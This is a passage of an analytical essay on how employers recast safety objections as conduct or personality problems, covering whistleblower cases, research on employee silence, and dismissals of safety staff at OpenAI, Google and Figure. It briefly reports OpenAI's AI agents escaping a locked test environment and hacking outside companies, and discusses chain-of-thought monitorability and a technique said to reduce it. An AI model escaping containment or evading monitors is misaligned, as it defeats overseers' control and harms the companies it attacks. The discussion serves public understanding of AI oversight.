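BART's managers could call the three engineers disloyal without claiming that they were wrong about the trains. Dismissal cut the engineers off from the tests and the contractors' reports, so their knowledge of the system started to become outdated. But it left their reputation for technical judgement largely intact, which made it easier for other engineers to support them.

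A diagnosis of mental illness would have done more damage to Petitt's credibility. Anyone who believed it would have had a reason to discount her 43-page report without checking its claims about fatigue. Only other doctors could clear her, because if she argued her own case, repeating a concern might look like a failing memory and accusing managers of retaliation might look like paranoia. Outsiders would also find the accusation hard to dismiss, because an airline can't ignore signs of illness in a pilot.

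Wetzel's concern was partly about Henderson, the manager who had accused her of harassment. An engineer accused of harassing a project lead can avoid the lead and still ask someone else to rerun the shutdown test. But Wetzel believed that Henderson was using investigations to frighten staff, and each time she told Shea so, she gave TVA's lawyers more evidence of harassment. She could have stopped what they considered harassment only by dropping her objection. If Henderson's complaint was justified, however, TVA had a duty to protect Henderson from these messages.

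OceanGate's lawsuit accused Lochridge of revealing confidential information. That made it risky for him to show his inspection report to an independent engineer, who would have little to assess without it. He could still go to a regulator, but defending a lawsuit costs money even when the defendant has done nothing wrong.

### How often this happens

These cases can't show how common such treatment is. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed federal workers in 1992 and 2010. In both surveys, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had experienced reprisals or threats of reprisal. The surveys counted reports of fraud and waste as well as danger, and many kinds of reprisal, so the share whose employers investigated them or sent them to a psychiatrist must be smaller.

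Surveys of people who have sought help as whistleblowers can produce much higher figures for retaliation, because those who suffered are more likely to seek help. For example, if 1,000 employees report safety concerns and 100 of them suffer for it, half of those 100 might join a support group, along with 9 of the other 900. A survey of the group's 59 members would find that 85% suffered retaliation, although the true rate is 10%. Court cases have a similar bias, since employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the fault have no reason to sue.

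A survey of current staff misses people whom the employer has already dismissed. It also misses the experience of those who expected trouble and kept quiet. Nearly all such surveys depend on respondents' own view of why something happened to them. At TVA, Wetzel and Henderson could both have sincerely reported retaliation.

There is even less evidence on psychiatric referrals. Morris cited research by Kenny, Fotaki and Scriver on the use of mental health against whistleblowers. It helps explain how such referrals work, but not how often employers misuse them. Dr Steinkraus, one of the Mayo Clinic doctors, recalled that during his time in the Air Force, commanders who wanted to get rid of a crew member would ask for a medical evaluation, though he said the request sometimes made sense.

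Delta's head of health services testified that the company's examiners had assessed about two dozen pilots under Section 15. Only two of those cases, Petitt's and one involving drugs and alcohol, had gone on to an examiner acting for the pilot. Some of the other pilots may have been ill, and some may have decided that challenging the assessment was not worth it. Without a second opinion or a hearing in those cases, an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies.

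## What recasting does to escalation and to the willingness to speak

Escalation is useful when the next person up can judge an objection better, or more independently, than the last one. After a company recasts an objection, the engineer can usually escalate it only within the personnel department. An engineer unhappy with how an adviser handled the complaint about the project lead can appeal to the head of personnel, and then perhaps to an employment lawyer. Both are more independent of the lead than the adviser was, but no better at judging the shutdown test.

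### What happens to the objection

Personnel departments have good reasons to keep files confidential. The lead should not have to defend themselves in front of the whole company, and the engineer may have told the adviser about stress or illness. But confidentiality also keeps the test result from people who could use it.

Suppose another team tests the same system and sees 4 failures in 150 runs. That alone is weak evidence, because a system exactly at the 1% limit would have at least that many failures about 6% of the time. Combined with the engineer's 6 failures in 200 runs, it makes 10 in 350, which a system at the limit would match or exceed only about 0.3% of the time. The head of testing would probably stop the release after seeing both results, but if the engineer's result is sealed in a conduct file, the other team's result looks like bad luck.

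A settlement also makes escalation harder. In the mediation described earlier, the engineer agreed to bring results to the lead first. If the engineer now goes straight to the head of testing, the lead can fairly say that the engineer broke the agreement. A director who learns of the mediation may take a second complaint as a sign of a grudge.

The engineer may also have less influence by then. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, describe what employees fear will follow a label such as "troublemaker". Colleagues would stop trusting the person and leave them out of discussions. Without information and cooperation, the person would do the job less well and lose more credibility. Even a simple question in a meeting could look like an attempt to cause trouble. If these fears are accurate, a label can cause the poor performance that later seems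 to justify it. Milliken and colleagues call their account of these effects speculative, and they based it on what employees expected, without following anyone who had been labelled.

### What the people watching conclude

The engineer's colleagues know that a complaint led to mediation and that the engineer has stopped talking about the shutdown test. Because the file is confidential, nobody can tell them that the lead apologised. They have to guess what happened, and they may imagine something worse.

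This kind of guesswork is central to the theory of organisational silence, which Morrison and Milliken published in full in 2000 and summarise in *Sounds of Silence*. The theory tries to explain why most people in some organisations keep quiet about problems that everyone can see. Morrison and Milliken trace the silence to managers who feel threatened by criticism, especially from below, and who assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. When an employee questions a planned change, such a manager may assume that the employee feels personally threatened by it or doesn't understand it. Morrison and Milliken don't use the word recasting, but they describe much the same thing.

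If someone criticises a decision and soon afterwards misses a promotion, colleagues may conclude that the criticism was the reason. They may be right, or another candidate may have been better. Employees repeat the story either way, and people who have never been punished for speaking up start to believe they would be. Managers notice only that nobody is complaining, and may take this for agreement.

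Even when several people could report the same danger, a modest loss of willingness can greatly raise the chance that nobody does. If five technicians notice a fault and each has a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 3%. If a colleague's experience cuts each technician's chance to 20%, the chance that nobody reports it rises to about 33%. These figures assume the technicians decide independently. The risk is higher still if they talk first and all reach the same gloomy conclusion.

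Morrison and Milliken proposed an explanation but did not test it. In the 2003 study, Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees, all part-time business students at one large urban university, for 25 to 45 minutes each about what they had kept to themselves at work. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a superior, and 26 of those thought that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it.

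Participants most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 15 people mentioned. Another 14 had kept quiet about problems in how their organisation worked. Physical danger was not among the main categories, unsurprisingly, since many participants worked in finance, consulting or advertising. The reasons they gave for staying silent were mostly social.

| Feared or expected result of speaking up | People out of 40 |
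|---|---|
| A negative label, such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 12 |
| Damaged relationships | 11 |
| No change | 10 |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion | 9 |
| Harm to someone else | 8 |

Most people gave more than one reason, so the rows overlap. The differences are also too small to support a ranking. If two people had answered differently, retaliation could have ranked above futility. The table suggests that an employer can discourage people from speaking without punishing anyone, because some of them worry about what their colleagues will think. *‘Be a Model, Not a Critic’* cites other researchers' finding that people described quiet colleagues favorably, as "fitting in" or knowing how to "play the game".

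Some participants kept quiet because of what had happened to other people. One woman in financial services knew that a colleague had raised an issue with the boss and been told, "you got what you deserved". She concluded that speaking up would get her nowhere and only make her look bad.

### Rules that nobody has tested

Employees also have general beliefs about when it is safe to speak, which they may apply without any evidence about their own manager. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, examined these beliefs in four studies. According to HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, they interviewed more than 230 employees of a multinational technology company, who had withheld even ideas for improving a work process. A survey then checked whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs. In the last two studies, Detert and Edmondson developed questionnaires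 to measure five of the beliefs and found that these beliefs helped predict silence beyond what other measures explained.

The blog From the pages lists the five in *Implicit voice theories* (2012). In plain terms, they are:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- Nobody should speak up without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
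- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up is bad for a career.

These beliefs are hard to correct because people who act on them never find out whether they were wrong. A technician who assumes the lead would resent a question about the test equipment will not ask it, and so will not discover that the lead had the same doubt. But Burris's work on managers' reactions suggests that the beliefs are sometimes right.

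The engineer broke two of these rules by surprising the lead in front of the lead's boss. The mediation then put one of them in writing by requiring the engineer to go to the lead first. Colleagues who hear about this will probably feel they were right to be careful. The rule about solid data is a particular problem for safety, because a warning is most useful early, before anyone has had time to run 1,000 tests.

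### Fear or futility

Recasting can give people two reasons to keep quiet. They may fear being seen as the next "difficult" colleague, or they may decide that speaking up is a waste of time because, after all the meetings, nobody checked the safety concern, for example by rerunning a test. An employer's promise not to punish anyone doesn't address the second reason.

In *International differences in employee silence motives*, Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021) surveyed 8,222 people in 33 countries. They found that their questionnaire could be used to measure silence from fear separately from silence from resignation, the belief that speaking will make no difference. Earlier research had linked fearful silence to strong distress and resigned silence to something closer to helplessness.

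American workers cite futility slightly more often than fear as a reason for keeping quiet. Detert, Burris and Harrison used answers from 439 full-time workers in the Cornell National Social Survey. Of these, 26% said they had withheld problems or ideas because speaking up seemed futile, and 20% because they feared the consequences, according to an article that Lean Blog quotes in *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015). The same article reports that futility was 1.8 times as common as fear in a large multinational. But these surveys asked about everyday problems and suggestions, and people may have different reasons for not reporting that a system fails to shut down.

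Statistical studies favour fear as the explanation for silence. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, combined 162 papers and then followed employees for six months. They compared perceived impact, the belief that speaking up is likely to change something, with psychological safety, the belief that it is safe to speak up. Psych Safety's summary gives the results as shares of the variation that the researchers could predict.

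| | Perceived impact | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| How much people speak up | 67% | 28% |
| How much they withhold | 11% | 85% |

People speak up more when they expect it to work, and withhold more when they expect speaking up to hurt them. These can have separate causes because the same person can do both. An engineer may raise six concerns in a month and keep a seventh quiet. Sherf and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.15 between speaking up and withholding. If scores follow a bell curve, then in a group of 200, about 45 of the 100 people who speak up most would also be among the 100 who withhold most. So a manager who hears from someone every week may still not be hearing all of that person's concerns.

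Fear, then, is the better-supported explanation for why people withhold concerns. The papers on silence covered about 12,500 people, and the method didn't require them to know why they had kept quiet. *When is silence golden*, another meta-analysis, also found that psychological safety accounted for a large part of the explained differences in silence. However, the percentages are shares of only the differences the researchers could predict, and leave out everything else that makes people speak or keep quiet. Futility remains the better explanation for why people don't volunteer ideas. Raising a serious safety objection is riskier than making an ordinary suggestion, so fear probably matters more there too, but these studies didn't test safety objections separately.

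### Where people go when internal channels fail

The easiest option is to stay and keep quiet. Another is to leave without saying why. A woman at an internet consulting firm told Milliken and colleagues that everybody knew about a problem, nobody spoke, and "a lot of people quit". When people leave this way, the employer loses those who understood the danger, and the next person hired to run the shutdown test may never hear about the six failures.

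A leak can bring a specific document to public attention, but it often breaks a confidentiality agreement. The employer can then sincerely talk about trust, and the objection becomes harder to separate from the leak. Going to a regulator is legally safer and gives the objection to someone who may be able to demand the test log. But a complaint can also lead nowhere, as it did for David Lochridge at OceanGate.

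A collective letter protects its signers because a company can't plausibly describe hundreds of people as one difficult employee. The drawback is that they all have to agree on the wording. Hundreds may sign a statement that testing needs more time, but few will have seen the log of the 200 runs.

Employees of AI companies have used such letters for different purposes. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes one, "We Will Not Be Divided", in which nearly a thousand staff urged their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to take on work that Anthropic had refused, so the signers were openly disagreeing with what their employers seemed likely to do.

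"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was much less confrontational. It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it too. Willison (2026) reported that within days it had 1,324 signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

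A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said the pace of AI development might have to be controlled, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI also said in a statement, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that it hoped to contribute to the work.

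Employees took little risk in signing a letter that the chief scientist had signed and the company supported, so their signatures don't show that they felt free to object to a particular release. The letter does show that many AI workers were worried about the pace of development, but not that anyone had recast their earlier concerns.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on the social network X. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

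Coxon's argument was narrower than that phrase suggests. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. Mills (2026), who interviewed him for *Scoop*, reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but worried that it would have to if the race continued.

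The public replies from Anthropic were also about the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, act as intended. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said he mostly agreed with Coxon, but then published a plan for Anthropic to keep building.

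Coxon's stated reasons were about safety, and colleagues answered him on safety, so the case does not show recasting. Both sides agreed there was a danger but still disagreed about what to do. An employee in this situation can find objecting futile even when everyone is polite and takes the objection seriously.

Coxon also faced suspicion about his motives, but from outside the company. Some sceptics think AI companies talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful, and Coxon wrote that the fears he described were not a "marketing stunt". He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which a determined critic could bring up, but neither shareholding is evidence of whether he was right about superintelligence.

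Leaving gave Coxon a large audience and a chance to address a public authority. Mills counted more than 115 million views of the resignation post within about a day. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing on AI* (2026) reported that he was due to testify to the city council on 5 October, alongside representatives of the big AI companies. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports. That could help people who lose their income by speaking, but it would also let an employer say they spoke for the money.

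### Does recasting itself cause silence?

The evidence is uneven for each part of the claim that employees stop raising objections when companies recast them. Researchers have shown that managers can think less of people who challenge them, that employees fear negative labels, and that people who feel unsafe withhold more. But none of the studies described here compared employees who had watched a colleague's objection become a personal matter with similar employees who had watched someone treat one as a technical matter.

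The most direct evidence comes from individual accounts. A man who worked in information systems told Milliken and colleagues that after he raised a concern about some policies, he was told to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He said he would have pursued the matter but couldn't risk his job, and had become a "yes man". He went quiet after being called a troublemaker, before any punishment, but he was also afraid of losing his job, so we can't tell how much the label mattered by itself.

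Canada's Phoenix pay system, which by one count had cost the federal government $1.5 billion, is a larger example. According to Queen's University's *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work*, employees who raised the alarm were told they weren't being "team players", which recast their warnings as an interpersonal problem. The failure was later blamed on a culture that did not reward people for sharing bad news. Those employees had already spoken, though, and the account doesn't show how many others kept quiet because of how managers responded to the warnings.

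Studies of supervisors come closer to isolating the effect. *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, published by SIOP, a professional society for workplace psychologists, cites research linking hostile supervisors to employees speaking up less later. Hostility can do harm without a formal penalty, but hostile supervisors don't necessarily recast objections, and a supervisor can recast one very kindly, as the mediator did. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys that identified a sense of powerlessness as a cause of silence. Seeing a test result buried in a conduct file might well make someone feel powerless, but that is an inference.

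Silence may also make recasting more likely. *Speaking up, falling silent* (Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck, 2026) examines the role of voice and silence in how a toxic culture emerges and persists at a technology company. If everyone else keeps quiet, the one person who objects is easier to dismiss as unusual. A survey at a single point in time would find recasting and silence together regardless of which came first.

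If staff become less willing to speak after safety objections are recast as personal conflict, fear of punishment is the hardest other explanation to rule out, because an organisation that treats objectors as difficult people may also be quicker to dismiss them. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said they feared a chilling effect. Even if someone measured that effect, it would not show whether recasting was the cause, because colleagues had also seen the researchers lose their jobs.

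An experiment could separate the effect of recasting from the effect of punishment. Researchers could show each employee one of three versions of the shutdown case. In the first, the head of testing reruns the test and rejects the engineer's objection. In the second, the company arranges a friendly mediation and nobody reruns the test. In the third, the company dismisses the engineer. Each employee would then find a different fault and decide whether to report it. If fewer people reported it after the mediation than after the technical rejection, recasting would have discouraged them without any punishment. The researchers would also need to ask people why they stayed silent, because those who expected to be labeled would need different reassurance from those who had noticed that nobody looked at the log.

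## Dismissals at AI companies explained by conduct, performance or trust

When an AI company dismisses someone who has warned about a risk, outsiders usually get a short statement from each side and very few documents. The company says the reason was a leak, a colleague's complaint or poor work, while the employee says it was the warning. The best-documented recent example comes from OpenAI, though the company has not released most of the evidence.

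### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 8 October the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI.

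Much of the letter is about monitorability. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitorability is how well people can catch a model planning something it shouldn't by reading that reasoning. Korbak had helped investigate why it dropped in OpenAI's Astra models, and Balesni was trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to preserving it. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Korbak and Balesni had also helped investigate the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code.

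It is hard to identify a specific safety objection that OpenAI rejected before it dismissed Korbak and colleagues. They wrote that monitorability was getting worse and that companies should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said publicly that it was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They also wrote that employees could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week of the dismissals. This makes it less likely that OpenAI dismissed them simply for their opinions. OpenAI could still have objected to how they acted on those opinions, especially how closely they worked with outsiders.

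### Three separate accusations

OpenAI's public statements treat the three as a group, but each of them describes a different accusation.

Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face incident. By his account, OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Forlini reports that Korbak was told only verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job.

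That reply doesn't fully answer the accusation, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company wanted to keep private. But according to ABC News, Korbak received no further details, so if OpenAI objected to a particular document or conversation, he had no chance to explain it.

Wang said that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had permission to access it so she could help with recruiting. Korbak and colleagues wrote that she asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and that IT failed to do so. The executive's emails appeared in her inbox, indistinguishable from her own. She clicked on a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

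Wang's account should be the easiest of the three to check. Her requests to IT and her message to the executive should have dates and times, and the mail system may have recorded which emails she opened. If she opened one and reported it immediately, dismissing her seems harsh, since the company's IT department had left the access in place. If she read dozens over several weeks, her explanation would not be credible. The accusation appears unrelated to safety, but Wang thought remaining staff would take the dismissals as a warning that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

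*OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (The News International, 2026) reports that Balesni said OpenAI dismissed him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. His work on joint commitments needed a lot of contact with people outside OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues wrote that he coordinated it with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

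Balesni's position differs from Korbak's because OpenAI had brought METR in for a defined investigation, while an effort to get several companies to agree has no such clear limits. The letter describes an "understanding" that senior executives supported the work. But an executive can support the goal of an agreement between companies without having approved every document an employee sends out to reach it. Emails between Balesni and those executives might show what they approved.

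The three also denied several rumours that they said were circulating at OpenAI. One was that they had leaked information to The Information, which on 1 September published an article about the Astra model and a technique said to make it harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they did not know the source and that the article had undermined their work on limits between companies. This is a reasonable argument that they had no motive to leak, but it doesn't prove that none of them spoke to a reporter. Another rumour concerned a memo written for the board, which they said nobody at OpenAI had raised with them.

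### Clear policies or unfinished ones

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). By contrast, Korbak and colleagues had written in their letter that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They wrote that Korbak had made every effort to follow the policies as they stood.

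These statements may be less contradictory than they look. A company can clearly forbid sending confidential material outside without approval and still have no settled procedure for deciding what an outside investigator may see. Suppose an executive approves requests by chat message for two weeks in August, and the company then introduces a formal review. Someone who relied on one of those messages followed the practice of the time, but an investigator reviewing the case in September won't find a formal approval. Establishing whether something like this happened at OpenAI would require the messages themselves and dated copies of the policies.

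The three also appealed to working norms, which is a weaker defence than saying that they followed the rules, because a norm may mean only that colleagues did the same thing and nobody complained. OpenAI was entitled to tighten a lax practice, particularly after a serious security incident, but announcing the change before dismissing anyone for the old practice would have been fairer. The letter includes a request that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Wang's defence, that she opened an email by mistake and reported it, would be the same under any version of the rules.

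OpenAI also said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", The News International reported. According to Forlini, OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including a number of violations, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

If OpenAI is right, the three either left out part of the story or never heard it. The company may have had a good reason to be vague, since describing the information could expose it. But "a pattern of misconduct" from three people could mean that each broke several rules or only one. A reader can't tell whether the email Wang opened is part of the pattern.

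OpenAI also praised the three for "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The praise sounds odd next to an accusation of serious misconduct, but it fits the company's position that it was judging their behaviour and not their views.

On 31 October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers at the company. Their request put pressure on OpenAI but added no evidence about what the three had done.

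One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. The work with METR did not end. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) it announced agreements with four, including METR. It is harder to find out whether employees now speak to METR as freely as Korbak did.

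### Leopold Aschenbrenner and two documents

OpenAI had fired people over alleged leaks before. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had also spent time on safety. They could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. Much more is now known about Aschenbrenner's case than about Izmailov's, mainly because Aschenbrenner talked about it publicly.

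Aschenbrenner worried that OpenAI did too little to stop spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing its secrets. He wrote a memo about this and, after a major security incident, shared it with the board. According to Aschenbrenner, whose account appears in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn*, the HR department gave him an official warning for sending the memo to the board and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

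If this account is accurate, it is a clear case of recasting. A security expert could have tested whether OpenAI's secrets were easy to steal, but the warning to Aschenbrenner was about prejudice and tone. Even if a complaint about the memo's wording was fair, someone would still have had to check the company's security.

The alleged leak involved a different document. Aschenbrenner said that he had written some ideas about future safety and security measures, removed anything sensitive and sent them to three outside researchers for comments. By his account, the part OpenAI considered confidential was a passage about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. Balesni later said that he too had removed sensitive details before sharing material. An employee who does this in good faith may still disagree with the employer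 about which details are sensitive, so it is safer to have someone else check.

OpenAI has said that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his dismissal. Aschenbrenner said the company told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. He also said that before the dismissal he faced questions about his team's loyalty to the company and his own actions during the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

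The leak and the memo could both have contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI may have sincerely believed that the employee broke a confidentiality rule and deserved some penalty, but chosen dismissal over a milder penalty because of the memo. It would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who sent similar drafts to outsiders but had not criticised its security.

### Timnit Gebru and a disputed resignation

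Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company in December 2020. She and Google disagree about whether she was dismissed. She had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models. It argued, among other things, that these models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text, and produce fluent writing that people mistake for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names.

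Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper. She wrote that if the company refused, she would work out a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's treatment of the paper and its work on diversity. Google answered that it accepted her resignation. It ended her employment immediately because parts of the email to the group were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru said that she had not resigned and Google had fired her.

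Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, also gave staff a technical objection to the paper. He wrote that it ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient, and that the authors had submitted it a day before the deadline when reviewers needed two weeks. The objection about missing research was reasonable, but a reviewer who finds gaps in a paper normally asks the authors to fill them, and Google had asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Members of Gebru's team replied that reviewers often approved papers at much shorter notice. As at OpenAI six years later, the employer relied on a written rule and colleagues responded by describing the usual practice.

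More of the evidence is public than in most such cases, because Gebru's email to the group and Dean's message to staff both came out. People can still disagree about whether Google accepted her resignation or fired her, depending on whether they read "meet these conditions or I'll leave" as an offer to resign or as the start of a negotiation. Google completed an internal review in February 2021 and changed some of its policies, but it did not publish the findings.

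By the end, people outside the company were mostly arguing about how Google had treated Gebru, and few were arguing about whether the paper had left out important research on efficiency. Both questions were serious, but outsiders could form an opinion on her treatment far more easily.

### Ryan Beiermeister and a discrimination complaint

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, over an allegation of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation false. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotic conversations. She had told colleagues she doubted the company could keep this material away from teenagers. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

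An allegation like this is harder for outsiders to assess than one about confidential documents because it involves another employee, who may have a genuine complaint and is entitled to privacy. OpenAI could not publish much of its investigation without exposing that colleague, and Beiermeister can't easily disprove a complaint the public hasn't seen.

Even a reliable finding on the discrimination complaint would not settle why Beiermeister was dismissed or whether the age checks work. If she did not discriminate, her managers might still have honestly believed that she did, which would make the dismissal a mistake rather than a pretext. The age checks would need a separate test, such as measuring how often the system classifies a fifteen-year-old as an adult.

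### Robert Gruendel and Figure AI

Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, dismissed its head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, in September 2025, days after what he calls his most direct and best-documented safety warnings. He sued the company in federal court in California that November. He says in his complaint that he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also says that the company weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors.

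Figure said that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that it would discredit his claims in court. According to the complaint, the company had told him that the reason was a change in business direction. If so, the differing reasons may be a sign of pretext, but managers sometimes give a gentler reason in private to spare someone's feelings and mention poor work only when there is a lawsuit.

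The timing also fits more than one explanation. Figure may have dismissed Gruendel because of his warnings, or he may have put more of them in writing because he could see that he was about to lose his job. Appraisals from before the warnings would help show which is more likely. If they were good, Figure would have to explain what changed in so short a time. If managers had been criticising his work for months, the timing would be much weaker evidence that the warnings led to his dismissal.

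Engineers can test his technical claim independently of all this by measuring how hard a robot's arm strikes a test dummy and comparing the force with what a skull can withstand.

### Comparing the reasons

The companies gave several kinds of reason, and different records would help to test each one.

| Person | Company's reason | Records that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Mishandled information, lost trust | His messages to METR, and the rules on the day he sent them |
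| Wang | Mishandled information, lost trust | IT requests and mail logs |
| Balesni | Mishandled information, lost trust | The documents he shared, and any approval from executives |
| Aschenbrenner | Leaking | The document he sent out, and how OpenAI treated similar cases |
| Gebru | Resignation, and an email unsuitable for a manager | The emails, which are largely public |
| Beiermeister | Discrimination | The colleague's complaint and the investigation file |
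| Gruendel | Poor performance | Appraisals from before his warnings |

Four of the seven cases involve confidential information. Safety researchers need to discuss unreleased systems with outside evaluators or colleagues at other companies more often than most staff do, so they would be accused of mishandling confidential information more often even if every employer acted fairly. The accusation would also be easy to misuse, since someone who sends hundreds of messages to outsiders has probably made a mistake in at least one of them.

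A claim of lost trust is harder to test than one about conduct or performance. An investigator can check whether an employee sent a file or missed a deadline, but a manager who says "I no longer trust you" is usually telling the truth, whatever caused the distrust. It is more useful to find out what the employee did to lose that trust. For Korbak, the only reason made public is the way he communicated with METR.

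### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Calculating how often AI companies dismiss people for raising safety concerns would require two numbers that aren't available: how many people were dismissed for that reason and how many raised concerns. The companies deny that any of these people lost their jobs for that reason, and nobody outside knows how many employees have raised concerns and kept their jobs.

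Dividing the three dismissals by the 394 OpenAI employees who, according to Korbak and colleagues, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter would give a meaningless figure of less than 1%. Signing that letter carried little risk, and the 394 leave out anyone who objected privately and signed nothing.

Some overlap between objectors and dismissed employees would also happen by chance. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, dismisses 2% of them in a year, and one employee in ten has raised a safety concern. If raising a concern had no effect on dismissals, about 10 of the 100 people dismissed would still have raised one. Some of the 10 would sincerely believe they were dismissed for it, and a news story about three of them would be convincing even though their concerns had played no part.

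The publicised cases could just as easily be a small part of a larger problem. Some people accept a settlement that prevents them from talking, and others resign when they expect to be dismissed. A lawsuit can make a case public, as when a former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026, but suing is expensive and can put off future employers. Five of the seven people in the table worked at OpenAI, which may reflect something about OpenAI itself or just how closely reporters watch it. Comparing it fairly with Google or Figure would require all three companies to disclose how many employees had raised safety concerns and how many of those still worked there a year later.

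## Leadership disputes at OpenAI told as power struggles or management problems

When executives or directors fight over safety, the winners often gain authority, and a senior executive might end up running the company. Observers therefore have more reason to suspect ambition than when an engineer objects to a release. They may be right, but an executive who sincerely thinks a colleague is reckless will also want that colleague to have less power.

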